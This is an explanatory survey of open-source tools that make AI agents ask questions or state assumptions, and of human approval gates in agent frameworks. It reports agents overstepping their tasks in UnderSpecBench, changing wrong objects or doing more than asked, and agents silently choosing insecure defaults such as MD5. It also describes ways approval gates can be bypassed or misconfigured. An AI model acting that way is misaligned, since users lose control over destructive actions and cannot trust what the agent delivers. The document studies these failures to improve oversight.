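# Open-source tools for checking the reasoning and assumptions of AI agents in the mid-2020s

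## What must a tool do to surface an agent's assumptions?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The tools let it read and edit files, run commands, search the web or use a company's services, and it can work for a long time unsupervised. People tend to give agents short instructions for long tasks. The agent makes its own choices about whatever the instructions leave open, often without listing them when it delivers the result. Many of those choices are what the person would have picked, but others are wrong in ways that nobody notices until much later.

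Assumption surfacing means finding such choices and showing them to someone who can accept or correct them. By late 2026, developers could use several kinds of open-source software for this: programs that make an agent ask questions before it starts, approval gates that stop a run until a person agrees to an action, second agents that review the first, scanners that search the records of past runs, and a few tools that extract assumptions directly. Most of this software is meant for a related purpose, such as blocking dangerous commands or catching bugs, and can do that well while revealing little about the agent's assumptions.

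### One coding run

The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is easiest to see in coding agents. Suppose a developer types, "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." Wu (2026) uses this prompt as a running example in *AssumptionMiner* and considers the code a model would return in a single reply. An agent would take more steps, roughly as follows.

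The developer's message goes first to the harness, the program around the model. The harness puts a system prompt before the message (standing instructions, sometimes hundreds of lines long, which the developer does not see), adds a description of each available tool, and sends everything to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to list the files in the project. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back, because, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, a language model keeps no memory of earlier calls. The model's next tool calls are to read a settings file, then write a new file called auth.py, then run the tests. After the tests pass, the model replies that the login system is ready. Since this reply contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop and shows the reply to the developer.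 *The irrational effectiveness of the Pi harness*, an essay on a deliberately small coding harness, sketches this loop in a few lines of code. Most of the work in a real harness is outside the loop, in things like error handling.

Everything that passes through the harness can go into a log, the stored record of the run. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the log kept by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A thread is a whole conversation, which is stored in a database and survives a restart. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final answer, and the items within a turn are single events, such as a message or the output of a command. Logs can get long, since one turn could include hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Logs can also be incomplete. Many models write out some reasoning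 before they answer, but if the provider releases only a summary of that text, or none of it, the harness can't store the full reasoning.

A developer who wants to build an agent rather than use a finished one starts from a framework, a library of ready-made parts. The line between a framework and a harness is loose. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, tried to distinguish the terms using three packages that his company maintains. He called LangChain a framework, LangGraph a runtime and DeepAgents a harness, but admitted that the terms still overlap. In LangChain's documentation, the framework supplies abstractions and integrations, while the harness comes with tools and prompts already in place. The runtime supplies persistence and a way to bring a human into the loop. Human input depends on persistence because a run can wait overnight for a person's answer only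 if something saves its state. In ordinary use, "framework" also covers the runtime.

### What is open in an open-source tool

The harness and the model are separate pieces of software, and "open source" often describes only the harness. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, so anyone can read how it builds a prompt and change it. By default, though, the program sends its requests to a closed model through OpenAI's paid service. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the harness can also work with any other model that has a compatible interface. Anthropic's Claude Code has a closed harness and a closed model, although users have pieced together its prompts, according to *The irrational effectiveness of the Pi harness*.

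If a tool that looks for assumptions has open code, users can see what it searches for and what instructions it gives the model. Providers still charge for every token (a fragment of a word) the model reads, so a long log costs more to review. If the model runs somewhere else, the log also leaves the user's machine. And a provider can alter or retire the model, after which the same code may report different things.

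Wu's package, AssumptionMiner, is open source and lets the user choose the model. It runs with GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, or with freely downloadable models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on a single workstation graphics card. With the three local models that Wu tried, it found between 47 and 75 per cent of the known assumptions, so a published score for an open-source tool reflects both the tool and the model it was tested with.

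### What counts as an implicit assumption

Wu lists five things that a typical answer to the login prompt contains and the prompt never mentions:

- The code hashes passwords with MD5.
- Session tokens are plain random identifiers, with no signature and no expiry.
- After three failed attempts the code raises a bare exception, without a structured error or an HTTP status code.
- Sessions live in the program's memory, so a restart would log everybody out.
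- The program searches its records one by one, which gets slower as the number of records grows.

All of this fits in fewer than a dozen lines. The most worrying line uses MD5, a hash function. A hash function turns a password into a fixed-length string, so that a system can check a login without storing the password. MD5 is so fast that someone who steals the stored strings can test guesses against them at enormous speed. Wu's alternative, bcrypt, is deliberately slow. A test that logs in with the right password and then with a wrong one will pass with either function. Wu calls such defects "working-but-wrong".

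The paper's definition has three conditions. Take a prompt *p* and the code *c* that a model produces from it. A proposition is an implicit assumption of the pair if

1. *p* does not state it,
2. *c* behaves as if it holds, and
3. at least one alternative would also satisfy *p* but give a meaningfully different *c*.

Two versions are "meaningfully different" if their observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude. Versions that hash passwords with MD5 and bcrypt meet this definition, since the two functions turn the same password into different strings. Versions that differ only in the name of a local variable do not, because a user could not observe the change.

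This is a good definition, but its most important requirement, that an alternative would behave differently, is also its loosest. Wu's other example is a standard interview question, to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o answered in seven lines, in which Wu finds four assumptions. The function returns the numbers' positions rather than the numbers, stops at the first matching pair, and returns an empty list if there is none. It also uses a hash map, which takes more memory but runs faster, where a slower search would have done. A slower search can return the same answer, so the hash map counts as an assumption only if running time counts as observable behaviour. Wu evidently thinks it does. The exact wording of an error message is also plainly observable, but hardly anyone wants to be consulted about it. A tool that applied the definition literally would report so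 many trivial choices that the MD5 line would be hard to find, so any usable tool has to rank its findings.

Wu argues that software engineering used to move from requirements to design to code, and that each step gave people a chance to notice an ambiguity and settle it. A model that goes straight from a sentence to a program skips those chances and settles the ambiguities without stating its assumptions. Wu counts an average of 3.8 assumptions per task across 180 short programming tasks, but those prompts are ambiguous, so we can't infer much from the figure about careful instructions.

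The definition must be broadened to fit agents, because an agent draws on more than a prompt. If the agent had read a settings file that named bcrypt, using bcrypt would follow the project's conventions and require little assumption, while using MD5 would be worse than an unlucky guess. The system prompt might also tell the model to avoid adding new dependencies, in which case the model may choose MD5 because Python includes it and bcrypt needs an extra package. The choice would then follow from an instruction, but one the developer never saw, and the developer would still not have agreed to MD5. Agents also make choices that don't appear in the finished code, such as skipping a failing test they decided was irrelevant. A better definition for agents is that an implicit assumption is a choice absent from the person's instructions that the output relies on, where another reasonable choice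 would have given a different result.

### One developer's statement of the need

Unlike Wu, who approaches the problem as a researcher, Webber writes in *Surfacing ambiguities and assumptions* as someone who runs coding agents and keeps getting features he did not quite ask for. The blog post is undated, but a stored copy shows that he had written it by 6 May 2026. According to his GitHub profile, Webber co-founded GameCI, an open-source project for building and testing games made with Unity. The post is useful as a practitioner's account of what he was missing, but he measures nothing and compares no tools, so it can't show how often agents assume wrongly or whether his remedy works.

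His remedy is a separate process, outside the harness, that reads the logs and reports five kinds of thing. The right-hand column below applies each to the login run.

| To surface | What Webber means | A case from the login run |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The agent took something as fact without checking | The system will only ever run on one server |
| Implicit decisions | The agent chose something that nobody asked it to choose | MD5 for the passwords |
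| Ambiguities | The instruction allows more than one reading | "Credentials" might mean a password or a company-wide sign-on |
| Intention overrides | The agent quietly departed from the request | The code sets a browser cookie where the developer asked for a token |
| Scope drift | The task grew or shrank without notice | The agent also rewrites the registration page |

Of the items on this list, only assumptions and implicit decisions fall under Wu's definition. An ambiguity is a property of the instruction that makes an assumption possible. An intention override fails Wu's opening condition because the prompt stated what the developer wanted and the agent did something else. A detector can find an override by comparing the result with the instruction, but to find an assumption it has to notice something that the instruction does not contain.

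Webber thinks that the checking requires a second agent, usually with a human in the loop for now, because predictive models "always think they're right". This argument is weak because the second agent is also a predictive model, and if the first can't recognize when it might be wrong, it is unclear why the second would do better. A stronger argument is that a reviewer only has to look for unstated choices, without also having to finish the login system, and can run on a different model. Whether that is enough needs to be measured. Webber doesn't think planning ahead fully solves the problem either. In another post, he observes that ambiguities and assumptions often stay hidden even when people write a plan or specification first, and emerge only with the code, when changes are harder to make.

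He expected four capabilities to arrive soon: harnesses would surface assumptions as a standard feature, a secondary agent would validate the primary agent's reasoning, the overseeing and working agents would exchange feedback in real time, and the whole pipeline would improve its own detection rules. The tooling for this "doesn't quite exist yet", he wrote, and his own tool, Spyder, was part of a private project. He added that he would be surprised if real frameworks did not emerge within four to six months. Counting from the date of the stored copy, that period ends in early November 2026 at the latest. He did not say what would qualify as a real framework, so the forecast can't be scored until someone defines the term.

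### Six tests

Wu's definition and Webber's list suggest six questions to ask of any tool. The MD5 line can serve as the test case for most of them.

1. Does the tool record the choice? The log, or whatever else the tool keeps, has to contain the line that calls MD5, and preferably the reasoning that led to it. Omissions are harder. Tokens that never expire do so because of code that the agent did not write, and there is no line to point at.
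2. Does it identify the choice as a choice? A complete log will include the MD5 line among thousands of others. Someone still has to be told that the agent could have done otherwise and that the developer never expressed a preference.
3. Does anything judge the choice independently? A separate model call with its own instructions is the minimum. A different model gives more independence, and so does a person who knows the project.
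4. Does a person see the evidence? "Possible security weakness" is hard to act on. A finding that quotes the line, sets it beside the original request and names bcrypt as the alternative takes seconds to settle.
5. Can the verdict correct the run? Once the developer has said bcrypt, the code has to change, and it should change before the agent builds the rest of the system on top of MD5.
6. Does the tool learn from the verdict? A developer who accepts in-memory sessions for a prototype shouldn't have to accept them again tomorrow. The tool should also be able to tell that this was a verdict about prototypes, and raise the matter again when the system goes live.

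A tool that meets only some of these requirements can mislead. For example, an approval gate that stops the run just before the agent writes auth.py shows a person the proposed file and can prevent the edit, so it does reasonably well on evidence and correction. But nothing marks the MD5 call in the middle of the file as a decision. A developer who reads quickly and clicks "approve" can authorise MD5 without considering it, and the log will still show that a human signed off.

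## Can an agent be made to ask or state its assumptions first?

An underspecified request leaves out something an agent needs in order to act as intended. The agent can deal with this openly by asking the user, or by stating an assumption and carrying on. Given the login prompt, it might stop and ask how to store the passwords, or it might begin its reply with "I'll hash passwords with MD5, since that needs no extra package" and start coding.

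An agent that asks a question interrupts the user and stops work until the answer comes. If the developer left it running overnight, it could lose the whole night. The user may also have no opinion on the question, such as which hash function to use. If the agent states its assumption instead, it can keep working, and the user needs only a moment to read the assumption. But a user who reads it late, or skims past it, may find that the agent has built a whole system on a wrong guess.

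An agent can ask about an assumption or state it only if it notices that it has a choice. If the model treats MD5 as simply the way to hash a password, it will do neither. So it helps to know how often agents notice gaps without help before looking at the tools.

### What agents do unprompted

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out of their questions, they collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who rewrote each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 cases, the final version contained information that the original lacked. Scope, such as a time period or a population, was missing in 45 per cent of these, a precise technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent. The team then removed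 the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave three agents both versions. The system prompts included no warning that a question might be incomplete.

A language model sorted the responses to the stripped questions into three groups. "Ask" meant the agent requested clarification instead of answering. "Assume" meant it recognized the gap, stated an assumption and answered. "Unaware" meant it answered as if nothing were missing. As a check, the researchers labelled about 192 responses by hand, and the model's labels agreed with theirs almost perfectly.

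When all three kinds of detail were missing, the agents showed no awareness of the gap in 48 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the agent and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked most often, in 13 to 18 per cent of responses. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2 per cent or fewer. Both are smaller models trained specifically for this kind of research. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51 per cent of its responses on one benchmark, but that was exceptional.

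A second model scored how well each answer met the needs expressed in the complete question, and average scores fell by between 26 and 65 per cent when agents saw only the fully stripped version. For example, one question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Citations stayed largely sound across the stripped questions, so a reader could check the sources in a report like that and find little wrong with them.

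Wen and colleagues also found that answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than unaware answers in three of four conditions. I would be slow to take this as evidence against stating assumptions, because Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps.

The scoring also doesn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can correct it. Nobody replied to these agents, and their answers were scored as delivered.

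A wrong guess costs more when the agent can delete things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, introduced UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. The tasks include deleting old branches and rolling back releases, and each draws on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. The authors wrote every task in 32 versions, which vary in three respects:

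- how clearly the instruction states the intended action (four levels);
- how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels, from a full name down to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects);
- how much damage a mistake could do (two levels, a contained system or a shared one).

The environment and the correct action are the same in all 32, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. The agents worked in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off. A script compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right object, changed a wrong one, or done more than the task required. The last two count as overstepping. The figures below are percentages of all scored runs.

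| Harness and model | Correct action and nothing more | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped after an analysis or a dry run. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate of boundary crossings, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

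Vague targets hurt the agents' performance most. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9 per cent of the agents' actions were correct, against 8.6 per cent at the vaguest level. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that finds four old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't suggest a specific question.

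If that is right, an agent that asks sensibly about branches may still never ask about a hashing choice like MD5, because nothing in the login prompt looks like a blank to fill in. The benchmark records that an agent asked, but doesn't supply an answer and test what the agent does next. Its rates also don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because two of its three models are small, cheap ones and its instructions are deliberately vague.

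### Question tools and instruction files

Researchers were trying to make models ask clarifying questions well before coding agents became common. ClarifyGPT, a research system from 2023, generated several programs from one request and asked a question if they behaved differently. HumanEvalComm, a benchmark from 2024, tested whether models would ask about details that had been removed from standard programming problems or made vague. Both dealt with short, self-contained functions.

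In a coding harness, the most direct approach is a question tool, which the model calls like any other tool. The harness shows the question to the user and returns the answer as the tool's result. In a planning mode, the agent reads the project and drafts a plan without changing any files, and the user accepts the plan or sends it back. Both let the agent raise doubts, but the agent still has to notice them itself.

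Results from UnderSpecBench suggest that the harness may affect how often a model asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs under OpenAI's own Codex harness, but in only 10.5 per cent under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking an explicit option, and they advise users to choose a harness that has a question tool. But the model overstepped about as often under both harnesses, and its share of correct actions was lower under Codex, at 15.5 per cent compared with 25.3 under OpenCode. The extra questions seem to have replaced dry runs and correct actions, and to have prevented few wrong ones. Some of those correct actions may have been lucky guesses, in which case a question would have been better. The two harnesses also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a question tool.

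A simpler method is to give the agent written instructions on when to ask questions. Trail of Bits' *Ask Questions If Underspecified* is a skill, a reusable instruction file that users can install in Claude Code. It has four steps for the agent to follow.

1. Decide whether the request is underspecified. The agent checks whether the objective, the definition of "done", the scope, the constraints, the environment and the safety of the change are clear. If more than one reading is plausible, it should treat the request as underspecified.
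2. Ask between one and five questions, preferring those that rule out whole branches of work. The questions should be short, with multiple-choice answers and a recommended default where possible, so that a user can reply "1b 2a" or just "defaults".
3. Wait. Until the answers arrive, the agent must not edit files or run commands, except for low-risk reading that commits it to nothing.
4. Restate the requirements in one to three sentences, then start.

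If the user skips the agent's questions and tells it to go ahead, the agent must list its assumptions by number and get the user to confirm or correct them. This combines the two approaches well, because the user can leave questions unanswered and still see what the agent will assume. The file also tells the agent not to ask anything it could find out by reading the project.

The shortcut for accepting defaults lets a user approve a bad recommendation without thinking about it. If the agent offers bcrypt as the default and MD5 as the alternative, a user who replies "defaults" gets a good result, but the same reply would have accepted MD5 had the agent recommended that. The larger weakness is that the skill is meant for use "when serious doubts arise", according to the file's description, and the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly showed no sign of doubt. A user who wants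 the questions reliably should invoke the skill by hand at the start of a task, though the model still decides what is unclear. Trail of Bits gives no figures on how well agents follow the instructions.

### Spec Kit's clarification step

Spec-driven development puts the questions and answers in a document. The developer and the agent write a specification, a plan and a task list before the agent writes any code. GitHub released an open-source toolkit for this, Spec Kit, in September 2025. It supplies templates, scripts and commands for the developer's usual agent to use. In the launch post, *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), GitHub complained of generated code that "looks right, but doesn't quite work". A year later, Spec Kit had reached version 1.0.0 and worked with more than 30 coding agents, according to the project's introductory page, GitHub's *Spec Kit*.

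For the login system, a full run would go like this:

1. The `constitution` command sets principles for the whole project, perhaps including a rule about security.
2. With `specify`, the developer describes what the login system should do and why, leaving the technology aside.
3. With `clarify`, the agent looks for underspecified areas in the specification, asks up to five questions, and writes the answers into the file.
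4. With `plan`, the developer and agent settle the technology and architecture.
5. The `tasks` command breaks the plan into pieces of work.
6. The `implement` command has the agent write the code.
7. The `converge` command compares the code with the specification, plan and tasks, and adds any unfinished work to the task list.

The clarification step is optional. The short instructions for new users on the project's page go straight from `specify` to `plan`, and the default sequence on the documentation's home page also omits clarification. GitHub's *Reference* advises adding the step for "anything with meaningful ambiguity", and the documentation hosted by Mintlify calls it critical for complex or novel requirements. This leaves the developer to judge in advance whether the request is ambiguous. Developers who wrongly believe they have been clear need the step most, but they see the least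 reason to run it. One published copy of the command, *speckit-clarify*, tells the agent to warn users who skip clarification that the risk of rework goes up. But the warning is in the command's own instructions, so someone who never runs the command may never see it.

The order of the steps can also let a choice like MD5 go unquestioned. `clarify` examines a specification from which the developer has deliberately left out the technology, and the agent picks the hash function later, during planning or coding. A developer can tell `clarify` to concentrate on security, which might well bring up password storage, but the developer must already suspect a problem. At the end, `converge` looks for work that the documents require and the code lacks, but MD5 satisfies a specification that requires only that passwords be hashed.

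Spec Kit works better for questions about how the software should behave, such as whether sessions should expire and after how long. These questions belong in a specification, and the developer's answers stay in a file, which is more permanent than a chat message and can be read by both people and later agent sessions.

### What a specification should contain

A developer can fill in every heading of a template and still leave assumptions unstated. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (October 2026) tried to define what makes a specification sufficient. They derived ten dimensions of quality from an international standard for software requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, and the documentation of nine spec-driven toolkits. Seven come directly from the standard. The other three are included because an agent works from a specification, a plan and a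 task list, which have to agree with one another.

| Category | Quality dimensions | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Unambiguous, singular, verifiable | Each requirement has one clear meaning, covers one thing, and comes with a way to check it |
| Precise | Dependency control, complete | The documents state what the requirements depend on and cover everything in scope |
| Interpretable | Conforming, consistent, comprehensible | The documents follow a known format, use terms the same way and explain how they fit together |
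| Compartmentalized | Scope discipline, implementation-planning information | Required behaviour stays separate from technical decisions, and the plan records those decisions |

To find out how people achieve these qualities, the team searched GitHub in April 2026 for projects with specification files. Filtering and manual checks reduced 850 candidates to 114 projects that used specifications to guide agents. Two researchers scored the projects from 0 to 3 on every dimension. Both scored the first 36 to check that they agreed, and they divided the other 78 between them. For each dimension, they took roughly the top fifth of projects and labelled the passages that seemed to make the documents good, 5,675 in total. They then grouped similar labels into 40 practices. The team checked these against 30 blog posts, guides and similar sources, which added nothing new, and interviewed 15 practitioners,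 a majority of whom agreed with every practice.

Several practices deal directly with assumptions. One is to mark unresolved decisions in the text with a label such as "NEEDS CLARIFICATION", so that the agent doesn't quietly settle them. Another is to declare the assumptions and dependencies behind a requirement, and a third is to keep track of open items. One interviewee's team now writes "must" where it used to write "should", because an agent might take "should" as optional.

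The evidence that any of this improves software is suggestive at best. In the top third of projects by score, 11.8 per cent of commits (saved changes to the code) were bug fixes, compared with 20.4 per cent in the bottom third. But the top projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3, and larger teams may write both better specifications and better code. The density of bugs found by an automated analyser hardly differed between the two groups. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses to test. Their scores also measure the documents, not the assumptions the agents went on to make.

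The team has also packaged EPIC as a skill with two modes. The agent can score existing documents, quoting the passages behind each score, or draft and revise documents, marking whatever remains undecided. In one example, the agent found that a project's instructions relied on a file that only an unmentioned setup step would create. It added the step and turned policies the instructions had left open into questions for the developer. This is close to surfacing assumptions, but the team hasn't measured how reliably the skill does it.

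### Are early questions too hypothetical?

The main objection to asking first is that people can't answer questions well about work that doesn't exist yet. Many choices appear only once the agent is writing code, and a developer may not know what the right behaviour is until they see a wrong version. Webber found this with written plans. One practitioner Claudino and colleagues interviewed went further and doubted the need to plan for failures at all, since an agent "will typically ask what you want to do when something fails".

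That last argument works only for choices that cause a visible failure. When an agent chooses MD5, the tests pass, and the agent never reaches a point where it has to ask. The research agents that answered the wrong question with good citations didn't encounter a visible failure either.

The usual reply to the objection is that answering a question early takes less work than correcting a wrong assumption later. A user can say in one sentence that the login system will run on several servers, but rebuilding it after the agent has kept all the sessions in one server's memory may take days. Another interviewee in the EPIC study recalled having to redo big subsystems because nobody had stated the constraints. In deep research, a user who discovers a misunderstanding at the end has to read the report, work out what went wrong and pay for a new run.

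Answering many questions takes effort, even if each answer is quick. An interviewee who disliked splitting requirements into small parts called the result "way too much to track", and another pointed out that early in a project people just want to get something running. Five questions before a small bug fix would annoy most developers and lead them to answer carelessly.

The objection is right about some choices and wrong about others. A developer can decide how long a session should last, or say whether the company already has a single sign-on system, before any code exists, and much of the later work depends on those answers. Other questions make sense only after the agent has inspected the project. For example, it can't ask which of four old branches to delete until it has listed them. The best time to ask these questions is after the agent has read the project and before it changes anything,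 which is when a planning mode or the Trail of Bits file would have it ask. The agent can then show the developer real options before any work would have to be redone.

Early questions will miss most of the choices that the agent makes while it writes code, such as what to return when a search finds nothing. The agent could ask about the important ones during the run, if its framework can pause for an answer, or a separate tool could extract them from the finished code. How many of the agent's choices each approach would catch is unknown. None of these three studies compares agents' results on the same tasks with questions asked early, late and not at all.

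## How do open-source frameworks pause an agent for a person to check?

An agent can bring a choice to a person partway through a run if its framework can pause, usually at an approval gate. All the frameworks below can pause a run in some way, but some lose the paused run if the program restarts, and few let the person correct an action instead of just blocking it.

### One gate from start to finish

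In LangChain, the gate is a piece of middleware, code that the framework runs between the model's reply and the tools. One example in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* starts with the instruction "Delete old records from the database". The agent has tools for writing files, reading data and running SQL, the language in which programs query and change most databases. The developer has also written a policy, a list of the tools that need a person's approval. Here it covers writing files and running SQL, but lets the agent read freely. The run then goes like this:

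1. The model proposes a call to the SQL tool, with a query that deletes every record created more than 30 days ago.
2. Before anything runs, the middleware compares the call with the policy. The SQL tool is on the list, so the call has to wait.
3. The middleware raises an interrupt, a signal that stops the run. LangGraph, the runtime underneath, saves the run's state as a checkpoint and files it under a thread ID, a label for the conversation.
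4. The developer's application receives a request containing the tool's name, its arguments, a short description and the answers that the policy allows. The application shows these to a reviewer, and LangGraph waits as long as it takes.
5. The application sends back the answer with the same thread ID. LangGraph loads the checkpoint, and the middleware either runs the query or tells the model that the reviewer refused it.

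LangChain's examples save LangGraph's checkpoints in the program's memory. This is fine for a test, but if the server restarts, they are lost and the run can't resume. For real use, LangChain recommends saving checkpoints to a database.

### The four answers

A reviewer can answer in up to four ways, depending on the policy:

- **Approve.** The call runs as the model proposed it.
- **Edit.** The call runs with different arguments. The reviewer might change 30 days to five years.
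- **Reject.** The call doesn't run, and the model receives the refusal along with any reason the reviewer gave. If there is no reason, a default message tells the model not to try the same call again unless the user asks.
- **Respond.** The call doesn't run, and the reviewer's text takes the place of the tool's result. This is meant for tools that exist only to put a question to the user.

The last two are easy to confuse. If a reviewer blocks a deletion by responding "No, keep these", the model receives that text as the result of a successful call and may continue as if the records had been deleted. A developer can prevent this by leaving "respond" out of the policy for any tool that changes something. LangChain's example leaves it out for SQL but allows all four answers for writing files.

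LangChain warns that a large edit to a tool call's arguments may cause the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again, or do something else unexpected. In the example, a model whose original query would have deleted all records older than 30 days might find many of those records still there and issue the query again. To discourage this, the middleware puts a note before the tool's result with the arguments that actually ran, a statement that a human replaced the call on purpose, and the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." The developer can reword this note or switch it off.

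When the problem is a wrong assumption, rejecting the call with a reason will often work better than editing it. An edit fixes one query, and the note that goes with it shows the model what changed but not why. A reviewer who rejects the call and writes "we have to keep records for five years" gives the model a rule it can also apply to the next table.

### Which calls stop, and when

Checking every SQL query would be tiring, so a developer can set a condition for when a tool call needs approval. In LangChain's examples, the agent pauses before writing a file only if the file is outside its workspace folder, and before running an SQL query only if the query doesn't begin with SELECT, the keyword for reading data.

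These conditions make sense for preventing damage, but they are poor at catching questionable assumptions. Suppose someone asks an agent how many customers the company has, and the agent decides to leave out customers who have cancelled. Its query begins with SELECT, so nobody reviews it, and the wrong number could end up in a board presentation. The example condition can also miss harmful queries. If the database accepts several statements at once, a query that starts with SELECT and then deletes data would run without review.

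A condition can also cause the middleware to ignore the reviewer's answer. The middleware checks the condition before the pause and again when the run resumes. If the second check finds that the call needs no approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, a condition might require approval for payments once the day's total passes $1,000. If a payment is paused in the evening and a manager rejects it the next morning, the payment still goes out because the total has reset to zero. LangChain therefore requires the condition to give the same result for the same call every time. In practice, it should depend only on the call's arguments, not on the clock or a running total.

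A model can propose several tool calls in one turn. In LangChain's default mode, a single interrupt lists all the calls that need review, and the application has to return the decisions in the same order. In the newer per-call mode, each call has its own interrupt with its own ID, so a misordered list can't attach a decision to the wrong call. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. However, if an application sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their interrupts still appear to be waiting. Answering those interrupts again runs the tools twice.

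### Pauses that developers write themselves

Developers who need a pause other than for approving tool calls can put one anywhere in a LangGraph program by calling the `interrupt` function. The program can send the reviewer any data that can be written as JSON, and the function returns the reviewer's reply. LangChain's *Interrupts* lists several mistakes developers can make with this function, most of which result from how the pause works.

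When the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the whole node, the step of the program that contains the pause, instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. So any code before the pause runs again. If a node adds an entry to an audit log or sends an email before asking for approval, it does so again each time the run resumes. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

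LangGraph's pause function stops the run by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If a general error handler surrounds that code, it catches the exception and the run continues without asking anyone. When one node asks several questions, LangGraph matches answers to questions by position, so if the node skips a question when it reruns, it can apply an answer to the wrong one. Tests of an approval step built this way need to include a refusal, because a demonstration in which everyone clicks "approve" won't reveal most of these faults.

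### Gates in other frameworks

OpenAI's Agents SDK, an open-source framework for Python and TypeScript, lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval, either for every call or only for calls that a function flags. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run then returns a list of `interruptions` and a `state` object instead of running the tool. The application approves or rejects each item, and the same run resumes from that state. If the agent has called a second agent and the second one needs approval, the request still appears in the first agent's run.

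The application can convert the paused agent's state to text, store it and resume after the server has shut down. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* warns that the stored text includes the application's context, so any secrets in that context are stored too. The developer may also change the agent during a long wait, so OpenAI recommends recording a version number with the state and keeping the old version of the SDK installed for runs that started on it.

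In the approval flow that OpenAI describes, a reviewer can approve a tool call or reject it with a message, but has no built-in way to edit it. The reviewer can also approve a tool for the rest of the run, which saves clicks but covers whatever arguments the agent chooses later. For example, someone who checks the cut-off date for one deletion and then approves the deletion tool for the whole run has also approved later deletions with dates they haven't seen.

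A run can also pass through this gate without human review. OpenAI describes the approver as "a person or policy", and its short sample program prints "Approval required" and immediately approves the call. That's reasonable in a demonstration, but a developer who copies it will have a gate that approves calls without anyone checking them.

In Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to Microsoft's AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, a step in a workflow sends a request, which the framework emits as an event. The application returns a response, and the framework delivers it to that step. The request can be about anything, including approval of a tool call. According to Microsoft, a checkpoint includes any requests that are still waiting. When the application restores the checkpoint, the framework emits those requests again, and only then can the application answer them.

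Rao (2026) explains in *How Agent Frameworks Solve Human-in-the-Loop* that AutoGen instead treated the human as another participant in a conversation between agents. The framework did not suspend anything, so the conversation was lost if the program exited while waiting for the human's turn.

Agent Framework can also pause to send an agent's answer to a person before it reaches the next agent. The person either approves the answer or sends back feedback for another attempt, as Microsoft describes. This can catch mistakes that a gate on tool calls can't, because the final answer usually isn't a tool call. A research agent that has misread the question could search the web, write a report about the wrong thing and deliver it without reaching a tool gate.

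CrewAI also lets a person review an agent's output. Rao describes a setting called `human_input`, which pauses the program when an agent finishes a task and asks for written feedback. All the agent's tools have run by then, so the reviewer can send back a bad summary but is too late to prevent a mistaken deletion. Another feature calls a function after each step, which is useful for logging but can't block anything.

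Rao's comparison is second-hand and too strict in at least one place. Rao recommends only DeepAgents, LangChain's harness, for runs that have to wait for a slow reviewer and survive a restart. OpenAI's SDK can also support such runs, but the developer has to arrange the storage that a LangGraph checkpointer would handle.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer require confirmation for a tool, either every time or only above a set limit. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* gives the example of a tool that reimburses expenses and needs confirmation above $1,000. The developer can also have the tool request a structured answer. When an employee requests time off, for instance, the manager can approve fewer days than requested. This is a limited form of editing, and it works only if the developer has written code to use the manager's number.

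Google marks the confirmation feature as experimental, and it doesn't work with ADK's database or Vertex AI services for storing sessions. However, *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) presents ADK as suitable for processes that wait days for a signature. Google says the Python version of ADK can resume an interrupted workflow from version 1.16 onwards if the developer switches this on. Anyone planning to combine confirmation with resuming would do well to test a restart first.

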